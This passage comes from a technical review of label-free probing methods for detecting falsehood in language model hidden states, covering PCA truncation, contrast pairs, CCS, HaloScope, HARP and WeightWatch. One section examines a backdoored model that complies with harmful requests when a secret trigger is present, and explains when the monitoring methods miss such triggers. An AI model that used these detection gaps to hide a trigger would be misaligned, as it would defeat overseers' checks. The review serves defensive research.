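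The trained probes give some reason to want a better test. On the Twitter data they scored 0.85 to 0.9, well above the difference-of-means probe, and the cosine similarity between the trained and difference-of-means directions was mostly below 0.7. Training improved detection there by changing the weights on the same 64 components. A probe that benefits from reweighting those components might also benefit from later ones, and the difference-of-means comparison does not test this. On the Reddit data the trained probes were only slightly better, but 384 examples may be too few for training to find better weights.

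### Testing the discarded components directly

A decisive test would vary k, the number of components, from a handful up to as many as the training data allow. At each k, and for the full hidden state, the researcher would choose the penalty again by cross-validation within the training data. Otherwise, differences between widths would partly reflect how well the penalty was chosen, as the default-penalty results of Rathmayr and colleagues illustrate. Their tuned results come closest to this test. With the penalty chosen on the training data, the AUROC hardly changes with the number of components, and it is slightly higher for the full hidden state for every observer except the smallest.

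The remaining step is to train a probe on the discarded components alone, from k + 1 onwards, with its own tuned penalty. None of the four studies reports a score for such a probe. It can detect a signal that the full-dimensional probe misses, because its penalty can be tuned to the smaller variances of the discarded components, while the full-dimensional probe's single penalty must also suit the leading ones.

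The score is also easy to interpret. Different components are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with the label add up, and with unlimited data any signal in the discarded components would improve the detector. Under the Gaussian formulas, each AUROC corresponds to a squared distance Δ² = 2(Φ⁻¹(AUROC))², which for equally common classes converts to Q = Δ²/(1 + Δ²/4). Adding the two values of Q and reversing the steps gives the combined AUROC. In the two-dimensional example, AUROCs of 0.76 for the component kept and 0.85 for the one discarded combine to 0.94.

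Suppose a truncated probe scores 0.90. If the discarded components score 0.60 on their own, a probe that used all the components could reach about 0.91, and most researchers would accept that loss. If the discarded components score 0.70, the full probe could reach about 0.95 and would rank roughly half as many true-false pairs wrongly.

A score near 0.50 may mean that the discarded components hold no linear signal, or that the sample is too small to find a signal spread over thousands of noisy directions. Repeating the test with half the training examples helps tell these apart, since a score that rises with sample size suggests that more data would uncover more signal.

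Liu compared the direction for overthinking on medical questions with the direction for overthinking on science and mathematics questions. At one layer, their cosine similarity is 0.97 within the ten leading principal components of the medical data, but only 0.44 in the full hidden state. If the parts outside those ten components are unrelated, and the two directions are divided in similar proportions, more than half of each direction's squared length lies outside the leading ten. Liu attributes the lower figure to noise, which is plausible because the science and mathematics set has only 223 examples of overthinking. But a signal specific to each subject would produce the same numbers. A probe trained on the eleventh and later components, and tested on new medical questions, could distinguish the two explanations.

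## Contrast pairs, where truth is not always the first component

A researcher can raise truth's share of the variance by comparing inputs that differ in little else. A contrast pair consists of one question with two answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Both texts concern cats and have the same wording up to the last word, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels most of what they have in common. Difference PCA applies PCA to these differences and finds the direction along which the two members of a pair differ most. (Contrastive PCA, which had the lowest score in Lee and colleagues' comparison of projections, is a different method that compares the scatter of two datasets.)

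Truth is often that direction, but something else that differs within pairs can have more variance. Suppose topic adds a variance of 100 to single hidden states, and the average hidden states for true and false texts are 4 apart. Each direction also has noise with a variance of 1, independent between the two members of a pair. One answer in each pair is more cheerful than the other, which shifts its hidden state by 5 and is unrelated to truth. With equal numbers of true and false texts, the variances are as follows.

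| Direction | Single hidden states | Pair differences |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 101 | 2 |
| Truth | 5 | 18 |
| Cheerfulness | 7.25 | 27 |

Using contrast pairs moves truth from far below topic to far above it in variance. But it also amplifies cheerfulness, which becomes the first component. A classifier based on that component would do no better than chance at identifying truth, while one based on the second component would classify 99.8% of pairs correctly.

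### Contrast-consistent search and CRC-TPC

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed ways to answer yes-no questions from a model's hidden states without labels. They hoped to recover correct answers from those states even when the model's output is false. Let x⁺ be the hidden state for the text ending in "Yes" and x⁻ the hidden state for the same text ending in "No". They first subtract the average "Yes" state from every x⁺ and the average "No" state from every x⁻, because otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the answer word itself.

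Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe p to minimise the average over all pairs of

(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every text would also make this term small, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards 0.

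A simpler alternative, CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component), is difference PCA truncated to one component. It classifies each pair by whether its difference falls above or below zero on that component. Neither method determines which side means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but left T0 out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and CRC-TPC 70.1%, compared with 67.2% for answers read from the models' output probabilities and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. They concluded that truth often lies in a high-variance direction of the differences. However, an average of 70% could come from moderate accuracy on every dataset or from near-perfect accuracy on some and chance accuracy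 on others.

### When centring deletes the truth direction

Difference PCA depends on how the researcher orders each subtraction. Write the difference for question i as

dᵢ = x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ = a + yᵢδ + eᵢ.

Here a is the average effect of ending in "Yes" instead of "No", δ is the shift from false to true, and yᵢ is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The last term, eᵢ, covers everything else that differs within the pair. It averages to zero, and we can assume it is unrelated to the correct answer.

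If a share q of the correct answers is yes, the average difference is a + (2q − 1)δ. PCA subtracts this average, which leaves the covariance

Cov(e) + 4q(1 − q)δδᵀ.

When q = 0.5, the factor in front of δδᵀ is 1, so centring removes the answer word and leaves the truth signal intact. Burns and colleagues had this advantage because they balanced their labels. The factor falls to 0.36 when 90% of the answers are yes, and to zero when all of them are, which removes δ from the data that PCA analyses.

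That last case is easy to create by accident. A researcher with labelled pairs may subtract the false member from the true one every time. Each difference is then D = δ + e, and centring removes δ entirely. Reversing the order in a random half of the pairs avoids this. The average is then about zero, so centring changes almost nothing, and the second moment is

Cov(D) + δδᵀ.

Random order puts the truth direction δ back in the data, but δ may still not be the first component. If variation along δ is uncorrelated with variation in perpendicular directions, δ is the first component only if |δ|² plus the variance of D along δ exceeds the largest variance of D in any perpendicular direction. Random order also has a drawback for yes-no questions with unbalanced answers, because it brings back the answer-word effect a along with δ.

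With labelled pairs, a researcher can skip PCA and average the ordered differences. The average equals δ plus a sampling error with covariance Cov(D)/n for n pairs, so it approaches δ as n grows, however much the pairs vary in other ways. In the cheerfulness example, the average over 100 pairs would usually lie within about 15° of the truth direction, while difference PCA on the same pairs would mostly recover the cheerfulness direction.

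### The first five components on nine datasets

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) classified pairs with each of the first five difference components separately. They used the hidden states at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b at two positions, the answer token and the full stop after it. The table gives the accuracy of the first component and the best accuracy among the second to fifth.

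| Dataset | Answer: first | Answer: best later | Full stop: first | Full stop: best later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 (5th) | 0.56 | 0.94 (4th) |
| Spanish-English translations | 0.98 | 0.67 (5th) | 0.99 | 0.61 (5th) |
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.63 (2nd) | 0.51 | 0.97 (2nd) |
| Amazon reviews | 0.94 | 0.54 (5th) | 0.53 | 0.92 (2nd) |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.87 | 0.58 (2nd) | 0.87 | 0.53 (5th) |
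| EntailmentBank | 0.82 | 0.58 (4th) | 0.86 | 0.61 (3rd) |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.77 | 0.77 (3rd) | 0.81 | 0.67 (2nd) |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 0.54 | 0.71 (2nd) | 0.49 | 0.65 (5th) |
| RTE (inference) | 0.49 | 0.68 (2nd) | 0.58 | 0.66 (2nd) |

At the answer token, the first principal component separates true from false on most of the datasets. At the next token, its accuracy falls to chance or just above it on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, and a lower-ranked component carries almost all of the signal. The model and the texts are the same, so the rank of truth among the components depends partly on which token's hidden state the researcher reads.

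Truncating to five components would keep a nearly perfect truth direction on all three datasets, and a probe trained with labels on those five coordinates could find it. CRC-TPC fails because it keeps only one component and has no labels to choose another.

COPA and RTE are harder, since none of the first five components exceeds 0.71 accuracy at either position. Even those scores may be too high, because choosing the best component by its test accuracy favours components that scored well by chance. On SNLI, two components at the answer token reach 0.77, which suggests that the signal is spread over more than one direction.

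### Directions along which pairs move in opposite ways

Schouten and Bloem suspect that CRC-TPC fails at the full stop because it favours directions with high overall variance. The variance of a difference shows how this can happen. Along any direction, let V₊ and V₋ be the variances of the "Yes" and "No" states, and let C be their covariance across pairs. The variance of the difference is

V₊ + V₋ − 2C.

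Pairing cancels topic completely only if the two members of each pair have the same value along the topic direction. Suppose the variances V₊ and V₋ along that direction are both 100 and the correlation is 0.9, so the covariance C is 90. The difference between members still has a variance of V₊ + V₋ − 2C = 20. Along a pure truth direction with a gap of 4, V₊ and V₋ are both 4 and C is −4, so the difference has a variance of 16. Difference PCA therefore ranks topic first, even though the members of each pair have nearly the same value on topic and opposite values on truth.

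The remedy is to rank directions by covariance. Schouten and Bloem drop V₊ + V₋ and look for the largest −2C, which they call difference-relative contrast (DRC). In the example, topic scores −180 and truth scores 8. A second version divides −2C by the overall variance, V₊ + V₋, which gives −0.9 for topic and 1 for truth. Both versions are eigenvalue problems, like PCA, so they need no labels or random starting point and return a full ranked list of directions.

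At the full stop, DRC raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.93 on comparisons, from 0.51 to 0.99 on cities and from 0.53 to 0.93 on Amazon reviews. It did not improve accuracy on COPA, where it scored 0.53 at the answer token and 0.48 at the full stop.

To find out why, Schouten and Bloem read the COPA examples with the most extreme values along the leading DRC direction at the answer token. In many of them, one option was pleasant and the other was not. For instance, the options following "The host served dinner to his guests" are that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. The leading direction was apparently sentiment. The second DRC direction predicted the correct option with 70% accuracy, so truth was present but ranked below sentiment, as in the example with cheerfulness. DRC cannot fix this because sentiment also takes opposite values within the pairs.

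The eigenvalues can at least show when the first component may not be truth. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was well above the rest, whereas COPA had two that stood out and SNLI had a flatter spread. A researcher can infer from a flat spread that the pairs differ in several ways, but not which of those differences corresponds to truth.

The same study explains why CCS often behaves like PCA. Over five datasets, probes trained on the confidence loss alone averaged 81% to 100% accuracy, while probes trained on the consistency loss alone averaged only 60% to 70%. A probe can be confident only if hidden states lie far from zero along its direction, so the confidence loss favours directions of high variance. The consistency loss still matters at the full stop, where median CCS accuracy on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews was between 92% and 98%, while CRC-TPC was close to chance.

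### Random pairs in representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) popularized difference PCA as a way to read concepts such as honesty and truthfulness from hidden states. A typical prompt presents an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The researcher records the last token's hidden state for each prompt in a set, subtracts the states in pairs and takes the first principal component of the differences as the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. The researcher then uses a few labels to choose the vector's sign and the layer.

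For behaviours such as honesty, each pair consists of the same text under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be dishonest. The differences between the two versions would all point the same way, so centring would delete the shift they share. Zou and colleagues prevent this by multiplying every other difference by −1.

For concepts such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues pair the prompts at random by default. The average difference is then zero, so centring does no harm. The difference between two independently drawn hidden states has covariance 2Σ, where Σ is the total covariance of single hidden states. Since 2Σ has the same eigenvectors as Σ, in the same order, random pairing before any rescaling of the differences is ordinary PCA with a noisier estimate. Any advantage the method has over PCA on plain statements must come mainly from prompting the model about truthfulness,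 which may increase truth's share of the variance at the last token. Zou and colleagues found that pairs can give better results when their members differ only in the concept.

Reading vectors work well on average. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, selecting answers by the output probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave 31.0% accuracy, while selecting them with reading vectors from three sets of prompts gave between 55.0% and 58.9%. But on other question-answering benchmarks, a small fraction of runs did much worse than the mean. Zou and colleagues attribute these failures to samples that happen to contain superficial features, which the first component then captures.

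Zou and colleagues also evaluate the difference between class averages, but for utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is. Their comparison therefore bears only indirectly on truth.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, applied the method to pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task. They describe subtracting the hidden states within each pair, centring the differences on their mean and taking the first component. Centring would remove the average shift from incorrect to correct code if every subtraction ran in the same order, but not if the order varied from pair to pair.

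Their scores don't show which of these happened. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the method picked the correct program from four candidates 50.3% to 56.3% of the time, against 27.5% for random choice, so the first component was related to correctness. However, centring doesn't completely remove a direction if the size of the gap varies between pairs. If half of the pairs are 2 apart along δ and half are 6 apart, centring leaves values of −2 and 2, with a variance of 4. PCA can still find δ from that variation, though the variance would be 20 if the order within each pair were random.

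Directions fitted to a few artificial tasks performed inconsistently. For Qwen2.5-Coder, they chose the correct program 63.0% of the time on HumanEval, an easier benchmark, but only 12.2% of the time on BigCodeBench, well below random choice. The tests compared these directions only with the model's output probabilities and its stated confidence, so they don't show whether the average difference would have worked better than PCA. The average difference would have been easy to compute, because Ribeiro and colleagues already knew which program in each pair was correct.

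### Planted distractors

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a great many features other than truth could satisfy the consistency condition of CCS, though Burns and colleagues had motivated the method by arguing that few would. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe that outputs 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not, has a CCS loss of exactly zero. The theorem does not show that a linear probe could express such a rule, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

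The experiments used three language models and three of Burns and colleagues' datasets, with 50 random starts for each method. In the first experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". The researchers then added the word "Banana" to both texts of a randomly chosen half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts of the other half. CCS, difference PCA and k-means clustering had all classified the reviews well before the change, but afterwards their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the pairs by the added word with high accuracy, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

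Subtraction should cancel the random word itself, since both members of a pair end in it, but the word's interaction with "positive" and "negative" survives. If the model represents the contrast between "positive" and "negative" a little differently before "Banana" than before "Shed", the difference gains a term +g for one half of the pairs and −g for the other. Centring over all pairs leaves this term unchanged, and g becomes the first component if it is larger than δ.

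A more realistic experiment inserted a random opinion from a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". The methods then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may represent whether the two sentiment words in the text match, rather than Alice's view. The algebra somewhat supports that reading, because her opinion is the same in both texts of a pair and largely cancels, while the words match in only one of them.

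The distractor did not always win:

- When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, truth stayed on the first component and the random word was on the second, so PCA remained accurate.
- T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, resisted the random words better, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect only after the researchers repeated it.
- In a version where Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers about companies, almost half of the CCS probes copied her errors, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

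These experiments show that a prominent distractor can displace truth, but they don't measure how often this happens. The distractors split the data evenly, which gives them the largest possible variance, and the random words were designed to stand out. The sentiment direction in COPA is useful evidence because nobody added it deliberately. In another test without a distractor, Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable wordings of a prompt for TruthfulQA. On Chinchilla, difference PCA was noticeably more accurate with two of them than with the third, so the leading component can change with the prompt's wording, which should not affect the model's knowledge.

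Truth remained visible as a weaker grouping in the three-component plots of the film reviews, which suggests that it had dropped in rank among the components but was still in the data. Logistic probes trained with labels also did well, but their scores are for the training data and could partly reflect overfitting.

### Replies to the distractor experiments

Burns argued that only a few features would look like truth, so a researcher could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many groups would help a model predict internet text.

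*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes more thorough centring, because the most prominent feature left after centring may not be knowledge. The method groups the hidden states into clusters and standardises them within each cluster. If the clusters separate banana texts from shed texts, and the two answers are centred separately, the interaction g is constant within each cluster, so centring removes it. Schouten and Bloem report that the method improved both CCS and CRC-TPC in various settings. One risk is that a cluster in which 90% of the questions have the same correct answer would keep only 36% of the δδᵀ term.

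DRC would not remove a planted distractor, because g takes opposite signs within pairs just as δ does. It would list both directions, and the researcher would have to choose between them. Schouten and Bloem see this as an advantage, because researchers can then use the same method to study features other than truth.

A few labels would often make that choice easy. Suppose a researcher labels 20 pairs and keeps any component that classifies at least 17 of them correctly, in either orientation. A component at chance would pass about 0.3% of the time, while the second component on cities, with 0.97 accuracy, would almost always pass. The COPA component, with 0.71 accuracy, would need many more labels. Labeling also works only for questions whose answers people already know, a restriction Burns and colleagues were trying to avoid.

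## Label-free subspaces from unlabelled outputs and from model weights

Contrast pairs reduce the need for labels, but a researcher must still supply two opposite answers to every question. Three other methods derive a subspace from existing material. HaloScope uses a model's unlabelled answers, HARP uses the matrix that turns hidden states into words, and WeightWatch uses the change that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) made to the weights. All three use singular value decomposition to rank directions, but the singular values measure something different in each.

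### HaloScope: distance from the centre as a label

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) starts from a collection of model-generated answers, an unknown share π of which are false. The method has five steps.

1. Record the hidden state of the last token of each question and answer, and subtract the average over all examples.
2. Find the singular vectors v₁, …, v_k with the largest singular values σ₁, …, σ_k. Because of the centring, these are the first k principal components.
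3. Give each hidden state h the score (1/k) Σ σ_j(v_j·h)².
4. Label every answer that scores above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as truthful.
5. Train a small neural network on the full hidden states to predict these pseudo-labels, and use it to score new answers.

Truncation affects only the pseudo-labels, because the network in step 5 takes the whole hidden state as input. The network can also learn from directions outside the subspace if the pseudo-labels are mostly right, but if they mainly mark answers on unusual topics, it learns to detect those topics.

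The score weights leading components even more heavily than PCA does. The squared coordinate along v_j averages λ_j, and the score multiplies it by σ_j, which is proportional to the square root of λ_j. A component with four times the variance of another therefore adds eight times as much to the average score. When Du and colleagues left out σ_j, the AUROC fell by 0.008 to 0.038 in four comparisons, so the extra weight helped on their data.

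Without labels, we can't tell which end of a component corresponds to false answers. HaloScope therefore squares the coordinates and assumes that false answers lie farther from the centre than true ones, which Du and colleagues expect when most answers are true. If the classes differ only in their averages, which are δ apart, and a fraction π of the answers are false, then the false average is (1−π)δ from the centre and the true average is πδ. The assumption then holds only when fewer than half of the answers are false.

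Suppose that the first component is exactly the direction of δ, and that the averages lie D within-class standard deviations apart along it. A false answer with coordinate X gets a higher score than a true one with coordinate Y when X² > Y², which means that X − Y and X + Y have the same sign. For Gaussian classes with equal variance, the sum and difference are independent, so the AUROC of the squared score is

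Φ(a)Φ(b) + (1 − Φ(a))(1 − Φ(b)), where a = D/√2 and b = (1 − 2π)D/√2.

For D = 3, a probe trained with labels could reach 0.98 at any class share, while the squared score does as follows.

| Share of false answers | π(1−π), which scales the class term in PCA | AUROC of the squared score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

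The two parts of the method therefore work best at different proportions of false answers. PCA is most likely to find the truth direction when true and false answers are equally common, but the squared score can't separate them in that case. When false answers are very rare, the score would separate them well, but PCA may not rank the direction among the first k. When more than half the answers are false, the score's ranking of true and false answers reverses. Du and colleagues do not report the share of false answers in any of their datasets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit false answers.

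False answers can also differ from true ones by being more spread out along the first component. If both classes have the same average but the standard deviation of the false answers is twice as large, the squared score has an AUROC of 0.70 whatever the proportion of false answers, while a linear probe performs at chance. The published results don't show whether HaloScope benefits from a difference in averages or in spread.

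### How well HaloScope works

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on two question sets that don't include source text (TruthfulQA and TriviaQA) and two that do (CoQA and TyDiQA-GP). The table compares its AUROC with that of the best of ten alternatives in each case.

| Model | Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
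| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Best alternative | 0.680 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.804 |
| OPT-6.7B | HaloScope | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.810 |
| OPT-6.7B | Best alternative | 0.639 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.753 |

HaloScope performed best in every comparison, though its lead on TriviaQA was only 0.009 to 0.014. It needs only one answer per question, whereas several of the alternatives sample ten.

The full detector still depends on labels, because Du and colleagues used 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of components and the threshold. They report no score for a probe trained directly on those 100 labels, so it is unclear how much the unlabelled answers added.

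A classifier trained on true labels for all 512 TruthfulQA answers scored 0.810, compared with 0.786 for HaloScope. This gap is too small to interpret. The test set has only about 204 answers, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.03, and using 500 unlabelled answers instead of 512 lowered HaloScope's score to 0.755. The classifier's 0.810 is also not an upper limit, because 512 labels are few for a neural network with thousands of input dimensions.

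Changing the source of the pseudo-labels gives better evidence for the subspace. With the same classifier and tuning, pseudo-labels from contrast-consistent search gave 0.691 on TruthfulQA, and those from semantic entropy (a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning) gave 0.660. The leading components therefore held information about truth in these answers. They also transferred reasonably well, since a subspace fitted to TriviaQA gave 0.763 on TruthfulQA.

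Other groups got less favourable results. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that HaloScope scored 0.762 and 0.853 on TriviaQA with newer models, but only 0.533 and 0.690 on TyDiQA-GP, where the original study reported 0.940. The two studies used different models, prompts and rules for marking answers correct, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Li and colleagues found more generally that how well a detector works depends on the task and the model.

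*SpanUQ* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.820 for HaloScope, but describes the method as PCA followed by logistic regression, trained on about 17,000 sequences. This appears to be an ordinary probe trained with labels, so the score is not evidence of how well pseudo-labels work.

The lowest average, 0.606, comes from the matched pairs of Lee and colleagues, where HaloScope scored 0.576 on TruthfulQA, 0.658 on HaluEval and 0.584 on FaithDial. Lee and colleagues note that HaloScope was not designed for this setting and that they do not dispute its published numbers.

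Given the formula above, the scores may be low because matched pairs contain as many true texts as false ones, which puts the two averages equally far from the centre. A probe trained with labels on five of the leading components reached 0.795 on TruthfulQA, so truncation had kept a signal that the squared score probably failed to use.

### HARP: directions that barely affect the next word

A language model ends with an unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the hidden state. Multiplying W by the final hidden state gives a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Hu and colleagues decompose this matrix instead of a collection of hidden states:

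W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, with the largest σ_i first.

If a_i = v_i·h is the coordinate of a hidden state h along v_i, the squared length of the logit vector is Σ σ_i²a_i². Directions with small singular values therefore have little influence on the next token. HARP keeps these directions, which Hu and colleagues call the "reasoning subspace", and discards the rest, which they call the "semantic subspace". Their theory is that a model computes its answer in the reasoning subspace and expresses it through the semantic subspace.

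The directions at the trailing end of this spectrum can differ from the low-variance principal components. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 10 and the hidden states have a variance of 1 along it, while another has a singular value of 0.1 and a variance of 100. The first adds 100 to the variance of the logits and the second adds 1. PCA on the hidden states would rank the second direction higher because of its larger variance, and HARP would keep it because it hardly affects the output.

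The largest direction of the hidden states can lie near the trailing end. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Hu and colleagues found that the dominant direction in deep layers was concentrated in the reasoning subspace. They computed this direction without subtracting the average, so it may mostly reflect the average hidden state, but the result still shows that a direction with little effect on the next token can hold large activations.

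In theory, the reasoning subspace consists of directions whose singular values are exactly zero. Real models rarely have any, so Hu and colleagues use the last 5% of directions, whose singular values are markedly smaller than the rest. That would be 179 of 3,584 dimensions for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 205 of 4,096 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. However, among sizes from 32 to 1,024, detection worked best with 256 dimensions, which is 7% of the total for Qwen and 6% for LLaMA.

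Removing the subspace from the final hidden state left the model's chosen tokens at the top of the ranking. This supports the claim that these directions matter little for the next token, but it doesn't show that they contain reasoning.

The decomposition uses no truth labels, but the detector built on it needs many. Hu and colleagues generate ten answers per question, label each by its similarity to a reference answer, and train a two-layer neural network on the projected hidden states. The network scores every token, and the answer's score is the highest of these. Across four datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.928 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.866 to 0.929 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

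On TriviaQA with the Qwen model, HARP beat HaloScope, the best alternative, by 0.075. But HARP trains its network on labelled answers, while HaloScope uses pseudo-labels, so the difference can't be credited to the subspace. The ablations below are more informative because every row uses labels and the same number of inputs.

| Input to the detector | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, NQ Open | LLaMA, TruthfulQA |
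|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of the hidden state, no projection | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.735 |
| Random singular vectors of W | 0.676 | 0.686 | 0.595 | 0.758 |
| Trailing singular vectors of W | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.885 |

The trailing vectors beat random ones by 0.196 on average, which is good evidence that they are more informative than a typical direction. But the ablations don't include a network that uses the full hidden state, or one that uses an equal number of leading principal components. Keeping a subset of entries is a weak substitute for using the full hidden state, since Lee and colleagues lost 0.112 on their own data when they kept 100 random entries. The ablations therefore don't show whether HARP's projection improves on the full hidden state.

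The choice of test questions may also raise the scores. Hu and colleagues call a question "known" if at least one of the model's sampled answers was correct. They train on 75% of the known questions and test on the other 25% plus all the unknown ones. Almost all answers to the unknown questions are false, so a detector can raise its score by recognising questions that the model cannot answer, regardless of what the model answers.

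HARP would fail where the evidence of an error lies in the directions it discards, which almost entirely determine the next-token probabilities. Those directions do hold some evidence, because perplexity, which uses only the probabilities of the generated tokens, had an AUROC of 0.831 on TriviaQA with the Qwen model. HARP still scored 0.928 there, so the remaining directions held enough information. If they had not, more labels would not have helped, because the classifier never receives the discarded part.

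### When the class is rare

The next experiment concerns hidden triggers instead of truth, but it isolates how a class's share of the data affects PCA. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a backdoored model, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret string. They recorded the hidden states from all layers as the model began its reply to 313 harmful prompts and 313 similar benign ones, then added harmful prompts that contained the trigger. The first two principal components separated the triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10.

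The triggered share falls from 33% of 939 prompts to 1.6% of 636, so the factor π(1−π) falls from 0.222 to 0.015. This makes the trigger's contribution to the total covariance about 14 times smaller. The mean shift would have to be 3.8 times as long to contribute as much variance as it did with 313 triggered examples.

Meanwhile, the factor for harmful against benign prompts rises from 0.222 to 0.250. If the two mean shifts were the same length, the harmful-benign distinction would contribute 16 times as much variance as the trigger, so it probably accounts for one of the leading components. The plots show only the first two components, and the trigger could still appear on a later one, such as the third or tenth.

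Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a concept detection benchmark, where PCA's F1 score fell from 0.695 on balanced data to 0.038 when 1% of the examples were positive. This is much weaker evidence, because F1 falls as positives become rarer even if the detector stays the same. A detector that flags 73% of positives and 37% of negatives in both settings would get these two scores. The experiment with 313 and 10 triggered prompts doesn't have this problem, since it changes the data used to fit PCA.

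### WeightWatch: directions from the change in weights

Zhong and Raghunathan use the model's weights to find the trigger without examples of it. In each layer, two matrices add their output to the hidden state, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. For each matrix, their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and takes the top 20 left singular vectors of the difference. These are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most.

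The trigger's frequency in later prompts doesn't affect the direction's rank, as a simple case shows. Suppose that fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts a matrix W to change its output for one input x. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of g xᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. After any number of steps, the total change to W is a column vector times xᵀ, and that column vector is the change's only left singular vector. This calculation doesn't use any user prompts, so the direction keeps its rank whether the trigger appears in a third of them or in none.

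Monitoring then needs only normal prompts. For each direction, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the hidden states seen so far, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range. Among n similar inputs, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low, so the chance of a false alarm across t directions is at most about 2t/n. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, that limit is 4%, and the measured rates were below 1%.

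In the model from the PCA experiment, one of these directions cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. It was the twelfth singular vector of its matrix, so keeping only the first ten would have missed it. Class share no longer affects how the directions rank, but their rank still determines which ones a cutoff keeps.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine combinations of backdoor and training method. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of the completions that used the trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" that are common in normal prompts and widen the normal range. Common words explain only part of the weakness, because when they repeated that case with unusual trigger words, the rate for completions rose only to 70%, although the share of prompts flagged before the model replied rose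 from 27% to 53%.

These tests show that the method works when a behaviour is rare in the monitored prompts, but they do not establish that it works when the behaviour is rare in the training data. In the models that Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned themselves, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger. A behaviour that changed the weights less could rank below the twentieth singular vector. In OLMo, a model with public training data, political content made up 2% to 4% of the sampled fine-tuning examples, yet no direction's description mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on data about a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour.

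The method also needs the original model's weights, with their dimensions in the same order. When applied to the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected triggers perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others. This dependence on the original weights limits its use for false outputs in general. If a model learnt a misconception during its initial training, fine-tuning may not have changed the relevant direction, so the difference in weights may not show it.

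### What takes the place of labels

| Method | Assumption that replaces labels | When it fails | Remaining use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | False answers lie farther from the centre along the leading components | Half or more of the answers are false and the classes have equal spread, or another attribute dominates the leading components | 100 examples, to choose the settings |
| HARP | Truth is readable from directions with little effect on the next token | The evidence of error lies in the other directions | Training the whole classifier |
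| WeightWatch | The behaviour came from fine-tuning and changed the weights substantially | The behaviour is older, changed the weights little, or is common in the normal prompts | None for monitoring |

HaloScope's assumption is the easiest to test. Before training on the pseudo-labels, a researcher can check whether false answers in the labelled validation set score higher than true ones. With 50 true and 50 false answers, the standard error of the AUROC near chance is about 0.06, which is small enough to detect a clear reversal.

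## Sparse autoencoders as a projection fitted without labels

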